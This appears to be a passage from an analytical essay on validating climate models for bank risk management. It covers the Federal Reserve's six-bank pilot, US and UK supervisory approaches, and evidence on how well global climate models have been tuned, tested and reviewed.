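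Rossi was harsher about integrated assessment models (IAMs). He pointed out that one published estimate of the social cost of carbon was $220 a ton while the federal government's was $37, and treated this as evidence that the carbon prices in climate scenarios are unreliable. That does not follow for the NGFS scenarios, because their carbon price is set at the level needed to reach a preset climate target and does not depend on estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon.

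Citigroup tested its oil and gas loans at carbon prices from $50 to $100 a ton. Rossi thought the uncertainty made the test of little use for decisions. But trying a range of values is ordinary sensitivity analysis, which SR 11-7 encouraged. A better criticism would have been that the range was too narrow.

Rossi also quoted the economist Robert Pindyck, who had written that IAMs create an illusion of precision. Rossi said he would have found it hard to defend using a model in his own organisation that had drawn such criticism. He concluded that regulators should not require scenario analysis based on models that "would not meet regulatory standards for model validation", and that banks should disclose the results or use them in financial decisions only once they met those standards.

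In the meantime he wanted banks to find out which of their loans were exposed to disasters and to estimate the statistical link between climate events and defaults. His own forthcoming research examined how the frequency and strength of hurricanes affect mortgage delinquency. So he thought some climate-related estimates could be validated, and a bank can test the link between past storms and missed payments.

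### The damage function as the main target

*Fed's climate scenario pilot is a waste of time and resources*, an opinion article published in American Banker as the pilot began, directed the same charge specifically at damage functions. It credited the physical models with significant progress over the previous decade, but compared relying on damage functions to steering a spacecraft with a handheld compass.

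The complaints were that damage functions depend only on temperature, rise smoothly with no sudden changes, use doubtful parameters and have little empirical support. The article called their validation "nonexistent" and said they "would never pass muster" in a bank. This is a more serious charge than Rossi's point about long horizons, because an equation whose form nobody can justify is weak on conceptual soundness, and validators can judge that without waiting until 2050 to see outcomes.

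The article's remedy is less convincing. It proposed a climate value-at-risk, calculated by simulating more than 10,000 outcomes from damage functions, adding rough probabilities for tipping points such as the collapse of part of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and taking the 95th percentile of losses. The simulations still depend on damage functions, although the article claimed that this approach would eliminate reliance on poorly constructed ones.

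Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modeller sets the loss at a × T², where T is the warming and a could be anything from 0.2% to 0.4% of output. At 4°C, ten thousand simulations give losses between 3.2% and 6.4%, with a 95th percentile of about 6.2%. If losses really follow 0.3% × T³, the loss is 19.2%, three times the highest value the simulations can produce. Running more simulations helps with uncertainty about a parameter but doesn't correct a wrong equation. A bank could not back-test the 95th percentile of losses over several decades either, so the article's proposed replacement would also have difficulty meeting the article's own standard.

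### What the six banks did

The banks were Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. The Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) describes two separate modules, both applied to the loans the banks held at the end of 2022.

In the physical module, each bank estimated how a severe hurricane in the Northeast would affect its home and commercial property loans. It then did the same for a disaster of its choice in another region. The banks chose hurricanes, extensive flooding or wildfires in the Southeast or Southwest. Each event had three versions: a loss with a 1% chance of happening in any year, a loss with a 0.5% chance, and the 0.5% loss with no insurance.

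The banks had to estimate how storms in the climate of 2050, with higher seas and warmer air, would affect the loans they held in 2023. They did not have to guess what loans they would hold in 2050, so much of Rossi's objection about horizons does not apply. The choice between emissions pathways made little difference, because the pathways and their physical risks diverge meaningfully only after 2050. Banks generally found that the rarity of the storm mattered more.

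The transition module covered company loans and commercial property loans from 2023 to 2032. It compared two NGFS scenarios: Current Policies, in which governments adopt no new climate policies, and Net Zero 2050, in which carbon prices rise steeply. The banks had to extend the scenarios themselves because the NGFS did not supply many of the regional and industry figures their credit models needed.

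The damage functions that the American Banker article criticized played only a small part in the exercise. In the physical module, the banks estimated damage to individual properties or small areas, using storm models or studies of past disasters. In the transition module, losses came mainly from the effect of carbon and energy prices on borrowers, and the two scenarios' temperatures could differ little within ten years. The article's criticism may be right about scenarios that run to 2100, but it does not apply to most of what the Federal Reserve asked the banks to do.

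### What they found

The table shows the change in the average probability of default, in percentage points. The disaster rows compare the rarer loss, without insurance, with the banks' ordinary estimates. The transition rows compare Net Zero 2050 with Current Policies.

| Scenario | Type of loan | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast hurricane | Commercial property | about 0.4 |
| Northeast hurricane | Homes | about 0.1 |
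| Disaster chosen by each bank | Commercial property | about 2.6 |
| Disaster chosen by each bank | Homes | about 1.1 |
| Net Zero 2050 | Companies | about 0.3 |
| Net Zero 2050 | Commercial property | about 1.0 |

A small share of loans fared much worse than the averages suggest. When banks modeled disasters of their own choosing and assumed no insurance, the default probability rose by more than five percentage points for about 9% of commercial property loans in the region. The averages also count every loan equally, regardless of size, so readers cannot convert them into dollar losses. The Federal Reserve ran only basic quality checks on the banks' figures and made no estimates of its own.

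Several design choices kept the results low. The exercise started from a period of strong credit quality. Banks did not have to include a hurricane's wider harm, such as wrecked bridges or a local recession, though most tried to estimate at least one such effect. Most banks regarded both transition scenarios as orderly rather than stressful, because the economy stayed healthy in each. The results are therefore poor evidence that climate change poses little danger to banks, and results from harsher scenarios would likewise be poor evidence that the danger is large.

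Participants told the Federal Reserve that climate risks were highly uncertain and hard to measure. Ellfeldt (2024) reported in *Major banks tried to assess their climate risk. They struggled* that Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress the banks were "at an early stage" of measuring these risks. Scott Kelly of the climate analytics firm Risilience told Ellfeldt that the scenarios were very unlikely to happen, but that this did not matter because the aim was to prepare banks for shocks that do happen.

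### Missing data and closed models

Some of the worst gaps were in property and insurance data rather than climate science. Banks often did not know how many floors a building had or what it was made of, so most relied largely on national or regional defaults from their suppliers. None had complete information about insurance cover and deductibles. Banks also made different assumptions about how much of a property's value was in the land.

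That last assumption can matter a great deal. Suppose a storm destroys 60% of the building on an uninsured property worth $500,000, with a $400,000 mortgage. If the building accounts for half the property's value, the damage is $150,000 and the loan now equals 114% of what the property is worth. If the building accounts for 80%, the damage is $240,000 and the loan equals 154%, which gives the borrower far more reason to stop paying. Even a perfect climate model would not provide the building's share of the property's value.

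Most banks bought data or models from outside suppliers. Several used suppliers' catastrophe models, and others shifted historical hurricane paths towards places where they had many loans. The Federal Reserve reports that the suppliers' secrecy and the shortage of historical data made it harder for banks to assess the models' performance themselves. Some banks therefore wanted to build their own models, while others planned to keep exploring suppliers' products.

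Even without seeing a storm model's code, a validator could change a building's age or height and check that the estimated damage changes by a plausible amount. The validator could also run a past hurricane through the model and compare the result with the bank's own losses, or run the same addresses through two suppliers' models. Agreement between the two models would be only modest reassurance if both filled in missing building data with similar defaults or used the same climate projections.

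### Different answers for the same borrowers

The pilot provided an accidental benchmarking test because some companies had borrowed from more than one of the six banks, so the Federal Reserve could compare estimates for the same borrower. For each loan, it used the year in which the probability of default under Net Zero 2050 most exceeded that under Current Policies. The banks' figures differed by more than one percentage point for more than 20% of loans to shared borrowers, and by more than five points for almost 6%.

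Suppose two banks have each lent $10 million to the same company and would lose 40% of it in a default. One estimates that the transition adds 0.5 percentage points to the default probability in the worst year, and the other estimates 5.5. The first expects to lose an extra $20,000 that year and the second $220,000. They can't both be right, so a bank that saw both figures would have to find out why they differ before relying on either.

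This is stronger evidence against the models than anything in Rossi's testimony, because it concerns the output a bank would use. But it is evidence against the part of the chain that estimates how a scenario affects a company, not against the physics. Both banks started from the same two NGFS scenarios, and they disagreed about how a carbon price would affect a company's costs, sales and investment, and about how much to trust the company's plans to adapt. The comparison also leaves out borrowers that use only one of the six banks. Those borrowers are probably smaller on average and harder to get data on.

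### How the banks' validators coped

All six banks used their existing model risk frameworks, but their reviewers faced limited data, heavy reliance on judgement, too little time and no way to back-test. Most banks said they could not apply their full set of controls, which would normally include validation. Most also said they had no time for a full internal audit.

They concentrated on conceptual soundness, compensating controls and overlays, which are adjustments to a model's output based on expert judgement. Overlays are reasonable where a model plainly omits something, but each one is a small unvalidated model. Some banks modelled only a hurricane's flood damage and scaled the figure up to allow for wind. The split between flood and wind damage varied significantly from bank to bank, and a reviewer would want to know where such a multiplier came from.

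The banks then obtained waivers or exceptions under their own policies. The Federal Reserve had already agreed to this in its instructions. It accepted that the limitations "may inhibit the application of certain principles for sound model risk management" and let banks use models that had not been comprehensively validated, except models they also used for ordinary business decisions or regular risk assessments.

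Most validation reports are confidential, so it is hard to know how much the banks' practice has improved since the pilot. The pilot is a useful record partly because the Federal Reserve asked all six banks the same questions.

### Would the models have failed?

Critics can fairly cite the waivers as an admission that the models had not passed a full validation. Rossi went further, saying that they *would not* pass and concluding that regulators should not require their use.

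SR 11-7, which was in force throughout the pilot, does not support that step. It let banks use models they could not back-test, as long as they disclosed the gap and put controls on the models' use. Early-warning tests would also have been available. Rossi's condition that results conform to the standards before anyone uses them in financial decisions was stricter than the guidance he cited.

On this reading, the pilot was an acceptable use. The banks disclosed the weaknesses, no loan or capital requirement depended on the figures, and the Federal Reserve published the caveats with the results. A bank could similarly use a rough hurricane model to choose 500 mortgages to review more closely. If the model wrongly flags 200 of them, staff waste some time reviewing those loans.

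The same model would need much stricter validation if the bank used it to price loans. Adding five percentage points to a borrower's probability of default, with a 40% loss on default, would add two percentage points to the interest rate the bank needs to charge. Many borrowers would go elsewhere, and those who stayed might be paying for an error in a supplier's preset values. A validator should not approve the model for pricing until the bank could explain why other banks' estimates for the same companies were so different. Validation would have to be at least as strict if the bank used the model to set capital, because an error could leave it short of capital or stop it from lending.

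Rossi's conclusion still holds for those uses. After the pilot, he told Ellfeldt that the models were "nowhere near ready for prime time in making hard money decisions". That claim is easier to defend than the general claim of 2021 because it covers only one kind of decision.

A bank that leaves climate out of its pricing until the models are good enough is in effect using an adjustment of zero, which hasn't been validated either. Its credit models reflect past storms, so they will understate losses if storms are getting worse. But a bad adjustment can be worse than none. If the true effect on a borrower is 0.5 points, ignoring it gives an error of 0.5, while using an estimate of 5.5 gives an error of 5. Which mistake is larger depends on the loan and the model, and for long loans banks may not find out for many years. British and American supervisors now differ mainly on how to weigh these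 two risks.

### American supervisors withdraw

In October 2023 the three American banking agencies issued principles for managing climate-related financial risk. They covered banks with more than $100 billion in assets, according to Alston & Bird's *Federal Bank Regulators Announce Rescission of Climate-Related Risk Management Principles*. The OCC withdrew from the principles in March 2025, according to Cooley's *Federal Banking Regulators Rescind Guidance on Climate-Related Financial Risks*, and all three agencies rescinded them on 16 October 2025, effective immediately.

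The agencies argued that their general standards already covered climate risk. A Federal Reserve memo quoted in ESG Today's *U.S. Federal Reserve, FDIC Scrap Climate Risk Management Framework for Banks* added that the principles "may be distracting large financial institutions from the management of material financial risks". Bloomberg Government's *Fed, FDIC Withdraw Climate-Related Financial Risk Standards* (2025) reports that the withdrawal followed pressure from President Donald Trump and Republican lawmakers.

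Rossi had opposed climate mandates for banks, so the outcome was close to what he wanted. But the agencies cited duplication and distraction as their reasons, and did not say that climate models had failed validation. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still expect banks to address all material financial risks. An American bank with many mortgages on the Florida coast therefore has to consider storms, but it no longer has supervisory guidance specific to climate risk. If it uses a climate model, SR 26-2 applies as usual.

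### Britain asks for more

Britain has moved in the opposite direction. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing climate-related risks* (2025), known as SS5/25, took effect on 3 December 2025 and replaced expectations from 2019. It applies to British banks, building societies and insurers, but not to the British branches of foreign firms. Firms had until 3 June 2026 to review where they fell short and plan how to close the gaps.

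The authority accepts much of what Rossi says about the evidence. It acknowledges that some data and models are not yet good enough to measure climate risks accurately, that scenarios may miss tipping points, and that historical data are not enough. But it draws the opposite conclusion, that a firm should use reasonable substitutes and assumptions so that no material risk goes unrecognised. Where the uncertainty is material, the firm should run sensitivity analysis and consider the results when deciding how much risk to accept.

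The expectations depend on how large and how distant the risk is. For distant risks, the authority thinks a written scenario, with numbers mainly from expert judgement, is likely to be more suitable than elaborate mathematics. This partly answers the objection about horizons, because a firm that describes 2060 in words and rough figures is less likely to mistake its estimate for a precise one. A firm with large exposures needs more detailed models for nearer risks, including catastrophe models for floods and storms.

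Several of the authority's demands are closer to SR 11-7 than SR 26-2 is. It expects models used in climate scenario analysis to be conceptually sound and supported by published scientific, technological and economic research. It expects boards to understand what the models can and cannot do. It also expects firms to scrutinise data and projections from outside suppliers more closely, and to balance their use of suppliers with in-house expertise.

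British banks must also use their climate analysis when assessing how much capital they need, a step the Federal Reserve's pilot avoided. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects each bank's regular capital assessment to show that the bank has enough capital for its material climate risks under severe but plausible scenarios. The requirement covers risks that may materialise within the bank's capital planning horizon, so a bank need not hold capital today against its estimated losses in 2080. But a mortgage lender that holds capital against flooding is still making the kind of decision for which Rossi thought the models unfit. It would need to show its supervisor the methods, assumptions and substitute data behind the figure. A lender that holds none because it considers flood risk immaterial may also have to provide evidence for that judgement.

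## Global climate models: theory, track record and review

Physical climate models come near the start of the chain that runs from emissions to loan losses. Rossi told Congress that these models could contain large errors, and pointed to simulations that had run warmer than observations. Scientists have performed most of the checks on climate models that banks were expected to perform on their own models under SR 11-7, although no regulator required this. The models have simulated global temperature well and some regions less well, but the results of these checks are harder to interpret than those of a bank's back-test.

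### Physics on a grid

Global climate models often use grid cells about 100 kilometres wide and time steps of perhaps half an hour. Their equations express the laws of conservation of energy, mass and momentum, which are among the best supported in science. Bank models have no equivalent, since no conservation law connects unemployment to mortgage defaults.

The weaker part is the simplified formulas for clouds and whatever else is smaller than a cell. A well-known one, from the meteorologist Hilding Sundqvist, sets the cloudy share of a cell at

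C = 1 − √((1 − RH) / (1 − RHc))

where RH is the cell's average relative humidity and RHc is the humidity at which the first clouds form. The reasoning is sound, because some of the air in a cell will be saturated before the average reaches 100%. But physics does not supply a value for RHc. At 90% humidity, a threshold of 80% gives 29% cloud cover and a threshold of 75% gives 37%.

That difference matters because global warming comes from a small imbalance between large flows of energy. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and sends back roughly one watt less. A 1% error in a model's absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts, more than twice the imbalance. Modellers therefore have to tune parameters such as RHc until the energy flows look right, and a validator would want to know which observations they used.

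### Tuning a model to past warming

In *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers* (2017), Schmidt and colleagues reported that the centres' tuning methods had much in common but differed in whether they explicitly used the record of past warming. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Germany did use it, lowering its model's climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) to about 3°C to match the recorded warming (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020).

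By publishing this, the institute met SR 11-7's standard for developers who adjust a model. But the match with past warming was then no longer evidence for the model.

A model can also match the past for the wrong reasons. Scientists measure the causes of warming as forcings, which are changes in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases have a positive forcing, while aerosols, mostly fine particles from burning fuel, have a negative one because they reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. The size of the aerosol forcing is uncertain. The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so warming is roughly TCR × forcing / 3.7. The two models below are invented examples.

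| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Transient climate response | 1.5°C | 2.5°C |
| Greenhouse gas forcing so far | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Aerosol forcing so far | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| Warming so far | 1.1°C | 1.1°C |
| Warming if greenhouse forcing reaches 5.0 and the aerosols are gone | 2.0°C | 3.4°C |

Both models fit the past equally well, so the global temperature record alone cannot show which is right. Validators need to check results that nobody tuned. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Climate models largely agree on how fast the planet's net energy imbalance has grown since 2001, possibly because modellers tune for it. But they differ widely in how much of the change comes from absorbing more sunlight and how much from a change in the heat sent back to space, and satellites measure each separately.

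### Seventeen old projections

The cleanest test of a climate model compares its projections with temperatures recorded after they were published. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both global temperature and carbon dioxide. They found 14 projections in 11 papers and added those featured in the first three IPCC reports. They then compared each projection with temperatures from its publication to 2017 or its final year, whichever came first.

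A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 projections met this criterion. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

Those results combine errors in the models with errors in the assumed emissions. The Federal Reserve faces the same problem when the recession assumed in a stress test does not happen. The researchers therefore also compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing, and 14 projections passed that test.

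| Projection | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell 1970 | Consistent | Too high |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | Too low | Too low |
| Nordhaus 1977 | Too high | Consistent |
| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | Too high | Consistent |
| Hansen 1981, scenario 2a | Too low | Consistent |
| Hansen 1988, scenario A | Too high | Consistent |
| Hansen 1988, scenario B | Too high | Consistent |
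| Hansen 1988, scenario C | Too low | Too high |
| The other nine | Consistent | Consistent |

Mitchell's projection is the most instructive failure. Gavin Schmidt (2019) explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* that it got the temperature almost exactly right because two errors cancelled: the model was too sensitive, and Mitchell had assumed too little forcing. Several other projections from the 1970s had milder versions of the same fault, so a validator who looked only at temperatures would have approved them too. They were too sensitive because they ignored the delay caused by the slow warming of the deep ocean, and they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

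Passing was also easier than it sounds. The real forcing is not known exactly, mainly because of aerosols, so the confidence intervals are wide and a mediocre model can fall inside them. A bank does not have this problem when it reruns a loan model with the actual unemployment rate. Hausfather and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect projection and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. The average was 0.69 on both tests, so a typical projection missed the observed trend by roughly 30%. That is impressive for the early 1970s, when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades, but the no-warming assumption was much easier to beat by 2001.

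The 17 projections are not independent tests, because three came from a single model and all were checked against overlapping parts of the same temperature record. Most came from simple energy-balance models, including the ones in the IPCC reports, which modellers had tuned to imitate larger models. Only four, from two models, came directly from the kind of gridded simulation that scientists use today. So the study is strong evidence for the basic physics of global warming, but weaker evidence that modern models handle clouds or rainfall well.

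One of the four researchers, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute where James Hansen built the 1988 model. A bank would not normally let a developer's colleague lead the validation. But the researchers published their data and code, so a sceptic can rerun the whole comparison. Outsiders can almost never do that with a bank's validation report.

### Hansen's 1988 projection

Hansen presented his results to the Senate in June 1988, and people have argued about them since. He gave three scenarios for future emissions and called the middle one, B, perhaps the most plausible. Scenario B projected about 54% more warming by 2017 than occurred. Its forcing also grew about 27% faster than actual forcing, largely because Hansen's team assumed more methane and more of the industrial gases that countries later restricted under the Montreal Protocol.

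The implied transient climate response separates the two errors:

implied TCR = forcing from doubled CO₂ × warming / change in forcing

The percentages below are those of Hausfather and colleagues, and the observed values are round numbers for illustration.

| Per decade, 1988–2017 | Observed | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Warming | 0.18°C | 0.277°C (54% more) |
| Change in forcing | 0.40 watts | 0.508 watts (27% more) |
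| Implied TCR | 3.7 × 0.18 / 0.40 = 1.7°C | 3.7 × 0.277 / 0.508 = 2.0°C |

Scenario B's implied response is 1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21 times the observed one, whatever round numbers are used. So a little over half of the overshoot came from the assumed gases, and the rest came from the model being about 21% too sensitive, which is within the uncertainty. RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, reached a similar result by another method. The model eventually warmed by 4.2°C when carbon dioxide doubled, and about 3.6°C would probably have fitted better.

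Critics prefer to look at scenario C. Climate Etc.'s *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018) pointed out that scenario C came closest to the observed trend, although it assumed that greenhouse gases would stop rising after 2000. The critics are right that this match does not count in the model's favor, because, as in Mitchell's case, too much sensitivity made up for too little forcing. The forcing correction does not work well for scenario C, because the ocean keeps warming for years after the forcing levels off, which makes the model look more sensitive than it is.

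The match has since disappeared. Between 1984 and 2017 the world warmed by 0.19°C a decade according to NASA's figures, compared with 0.28°C in scenario B and 0.16°C in scenario C. By January 2026, according to RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, the observed trend since 1984 had risen to 0.23°C a decade, compared with 0.29°C in scenario B and 0.15°C in scenario C. Scenario B's overshoot fell from 47% to 26% with eight more years of data, so any decision to pass or fail the model in 2017 depended heavily on the end date.

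### Fewer than two thirty-year tests

Climate scientists usually average over thirty-year periods, and the 56 years from 1970 to 2025 contain fewer than two separate periods of that length. By comparison, a bank can test its VaR model on 250 trading days a year.

Even bad models often pass two tests. A model that gives accurate 95% ranges for two thirty-year periods has about a 90% chance of capturing both outcomes. If its ranges are so narrow that each has only a 50% chance of capturing the outcome, the model still has a one in four chance of passing both tests.

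Each climate test contains more information than a VaR exception, which shows only whether a loss exceeded the VaR estimate. The trend from 1984 to 2017 had a margin of error of about 0.03°C a decade, so this one period was enough to show that scenario B had warmed too fast, but not to distinguish a perfect model from one that warmed 10% too fast.

Scientists have also found faster tests, similar to the early-warning measures in SR 11-7. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991, Hansen's group used its model to predict that the world would cool by about half a degree, and it did. The British Met Office uses essentially the same atmospheric model for weather forecasts and climate projections, so part of its climate model is tested every day. These tests cover fast processes such as storms and water vapour, but they provide little evidence about how clouds will change over fifty years or how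 quickly the deep ocean will take up heat.

The geographic pattern of warming provides further evidence, since a model could get the global average right but put the warming in the wrong places. Stouffer and Manabe (2017) revisited a projection they had helped publish in 1989. It showed land warming faster than the sea, the Arctic warming most and the ocean around Antarctica hardly warming, and the observed warming broadly followed that pattern.

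### Where the models miss

The models' more serious failure is in the tropical Pacific. Most project that its eastern side will warm faster than the rest, as it does during an El Niño. Gyuleva and colleagues note that the eastern equatorial Pacific has instead cooled in recent decades. Scientists disagree on whether the models are wrong or the cooling is a natural swing. El Niño tends to bring rain to the south-western United States and La Niña tends to bring drought, so a bank with farm loans in Arizona should not rely on a model that may wrongly project El Niño-like warming.

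The models have also simulated too much warming in the tropical atmosphere. Roy Spencer, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Alabama in Huntsville and a long-standing critic of the models, compared 39 of them with weather balloons, satellites and reanalyses, which combine many kinds of weather data. In his blog post *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, all 39 models showed faster warming than any of these three sources. RealClimate (2023) accepted that a set of 24 models clearly warmed faster than the observations, but argued that the set was heavily skewed, with the Canadian model CanESM5 showing distinctly higher trends. Either excessive model sensitivity or the wrong pattern of Pacific warming would produce this error.

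More recently, the models have underestimated global warming instead of overestimating it. The World Meteorological Organization put 2025 at 1.44°C above pre-industrial levels, behind 2024 and virtually tied with 2023 (Borenstein, 2026, *Scientists Call Near-Record Hot Year Warning Of A Shifting, Dangerous Climate*). In an article republished by Skeptical Science as *Comparing climate models with observations*, Hausfather compared three generations of models with the record up to October 2025 and found that the world had warmed by about 0.4°C a decade over the previous 15 years. For trends starting within about the last 18 years, observed warming has been faster than in 95% of the runs from the models of around 2011.

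Between 1998 and 2012 the world warmed more slowly than those same models had projected, and critics took the slowdown as a sign that the models had failed. Better ocean measurements and natural variability later explained much of the gap. The recent gap is larger. Hausfather thinks natural variability probably explains part of it too, and that nobody will know how much for a few more years. A bank that finds five exceptions in one week also has to work out how much of the result is due to chance, but it can do so within months.

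### Comparing models with each other

Dozens of modelling groups run the same experiments and publish the results through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The 2007 IPCC report drew on its third phase, the 2013 report on its fifth and the 2021 report on its sixth (CMIP6). *Systematic Benchmarking of Climate Models* (Hassler, 2026) describes how modellers have moved from comparing models to scoring large numbers of them against many observations. Banks have nothing on this scale because they keep their models private.

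Agreement between climate models is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them share code. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) drew up a family tree of them in *Climate model genealogy* and found that related models gave similar results. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n models is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 37 models and an invented correlation of 0.5, that comes to fewer than two. To limit the problem, Gyuleva and colleagues gave each family of models equal weight, and their results hardly changed.

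The comparison did expose a serious fault in some CMIP6 models, which represented clouds better than their predecessors but implied more than 5°C of eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. These models raised the average, so the CMIP6 models as a group warmed almost a quarter faster than the world had since 1970.

In its 2021 report, the IPCC combined several kinds of evidence to estimate a likely range of 1.4 to 2.2°C for the transient response, and based its main temperature projections on that assessment instead of the raw average of all the models. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, urged other researchers to do the same, for example by leaving out models outside the range. This largely answers Rossi's complaint about averaging good and bad models, at least for global temperature. But the hot models are still in the public archive, so a data supplier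 could still average all the models and sell the result to a bank.

The screened models match the warming since 1970, but this match is no longer an independent test, because scientists chose the acceptable range for screening partly by looking at past warming.

The screening may have been too strict. Researchers had estimated the transient response by plotting it against past warming across many models and reading off the value for the observed trend. Suppose a model's response is typically ten times its warming per decade. An observed trend of 0.18°C per decade then implies a response of 1.8°C. If natural swings in the ocean hid 0.04°C of warming per decade, the estimate should be 2.2°C. Gyuleva and colleagues filtered out an estimate of those swings, used data up to 2024 and added satellite measurements of the energy imbalance. They arrived at 1.9 to 2.6°C, compared with the IPCC's range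 of 1.2 to 2.4°C, and concluded that it was becoming harder to rule out the hot models.

The study, published in *Earth's Future* in 2026, gives a best estimate of 2.25°C, a quarter above the IPCC's 1.8°C. Aris (2026) reports in *The world is on track to warm 25% more* that Drew Shindell of Duke University welcomed the filtering but was not yet convinced that the radiation measurements were a good way to judge models, and that Gyuleva wanted confirmation from other sources. A bank in the same position would have to reconsider a restriction it had placed on a model, since the evidence for it had weakened, but would not have to remove it because of one study.

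### Checking the code

Climate models have hundreds of thousands of lines of code or more, written over decades by scientists who often have little training as programmers. In *Assessing climate model software quality*, Pipitone and Easterbrook (2012) counted the defects recorded in three models' bug trackers and version-control systems, which log every change to the code. For their size, the models had far fewer recorded defects than well-known open-source programs.

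A low count may mean that the code is good, or that nobody noticed the errors. Bugs are harder to notice in a climate model than in a web browser, because they may produce a slightly different but believable climate rather than a crash that users complain about. But the researchers could make the count only because the modelling groups kept a history of their changes, whereas JPMorgan's task force could not establish when the error had entered the VaR spreadsheets.

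Some faults appear only under unusual conditions, which is why SR 11-7 asked banks to test models outside the normal range. CESM2, a leading American climate model, had a sensitivity above 5°C. When Zhu and colleagues (2022) used versions of it to simulate the last ice age, the results were far too cold to fit the geological evidence. They traced much of the problem to an inappropriate limit in the code on the number of ice particles in clouds. After they removed the limit and shortened a time step, the model simulated the ice age reasonably well, and its sensitivity fell to about 4°C. The original version had simulated the present climate well, so comparing it with today's weather would not have been enough to reveal the fault.

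### Whether a climate model can be valid at all

In their 1994 *Science* paper, *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that nobody can validate a model of a natural system, if validating it means showing that it is true. Natural systems are open, so scientists never know all the inputs, and when a model fails they can't be sure whether the theory or an input was wrong. When a model succeeds, a different model might fit the same data, as with models A and B above. Agreement with observations can therefore confirm a model to some degree but never prove it. They thought models were most useful for exploring questions and challenging existing ideas, and they worried that government agencies would mislead the public by calling a model "validated".

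Their argument also applies to bank models, because an economy is an open system. If it ruled out climate models, it would rule out every credit score as well. The argument does not undermine SR 11-7, which does not require banks to show that a model is true.

In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), the philosopher Wendy Parker proposed a standard closer to the banks'. Parker argued that scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose instead of trying to confirm the model itself. Climate models are already known to be false in some respects, since they leave out individual clouds. The test should be whether the omissions spoil the answer to the question someone is asking.

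Judging whether a climate model suits a particular use is harder than checking how well it fits the data, because it requires explaining why success in one task is evidence about another. The explanation is fairly simple for global temperature in 2050 under a stated emissions path, because the old projections ran for up to forty years and the main cause of warming was the same. The argument is much weaker for rainfall over one river basin, which depends on winds and ocean patterns that the models often get wrong. No modern record exists for 4°C of warming, so the case has to rest on physics and evidence from past climates such as the ice ages.

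Parker's approach could tempt modellers to wait for the results and then choose a purpose that fits. Under SR 11-7, developers were supposed to state the purpose at the start, which guarded against this. Most climate models are general research tools, and their builders cannot know that a bank will use the results to price a mortgage. In practice, whoever uses a model for a new purpose has to make the case that it is adequate for that purpose.

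### Review without a veto

Climate models have had more competent outsiders looking for faults in them than most bank models have. Journals send papers on the models out for peer review, and anyone can download CMIP results and look for mistakes. For the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors had to respond to more than 78,000 review comments.

The IPCC's process is less open while it is under way. The economist Ross McKitrick, who has reviewed several IPCC reports, complains in Climate Etc.'s *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report* (2026) that the IPCC picks authors in private and forbids reviewers to share drafts or their own comments until it publishes the report. The IPCC then releases the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, whereas banks do not release their validation files.

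Like academic peer review in general, this system cannot stop anyone from using a model. The IPCC neither builds nor licenses climate models. It came closest to blocking any in 2021, when it discounted the hot models in its own projections, but everyone else remained free to ignore the advice. Many of the scientists involved also build models or work with people who do. They still found the fault and published it, but a bank supervisor would not want to depend on that happening every time.

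### The Energy Department's report of 2025

In 2025 US Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five critics of conventional climate science to write a review: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, McKitrick and Spencer. His department published their 141-page report that July, after less than five months' work. Part of it covered mismatches between models and observations, including the models' excess warming in the tropical atmosphere, which modellers had already acknowledged.

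The authors had relevant expertise and, unusually for critics of climate models, a direct way to influence a government decision. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to repeal its endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, on which federal climate rules depend. It cited the report at least 16 times in its proposal, according to *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* (Waldman, 2026).

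The group's incentives were a problem. Emails disclosed in court show an Energy Department adviser promising the group closer coordination with the EPA's lawyers and offering help with "targeting your work". In one email, Spencer hoped the group would raise enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the 2009 decision into question. He told Waldman that the group had been asked to address science, not policy, that nobody had pressed them about their conclusions, and that governments use IPCC reports in the same way. The group would still have fallen short of SR 11-7's standard that validators have no stake in the result, because it worked for officials who had one.

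Eight scientists at the department reviewed a draft. One called the draft's criticism of climate modelling an "unjustified (and at worst a biased) judgement". The adviser predicted in an email that the authors would reject most of the comments, but McKitrick says they considered all of them carefully and revised the draft. Outside scientists published a 459-page rebuttal. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in a separate report that the evidence of harm from emissions had grown stronger since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*.

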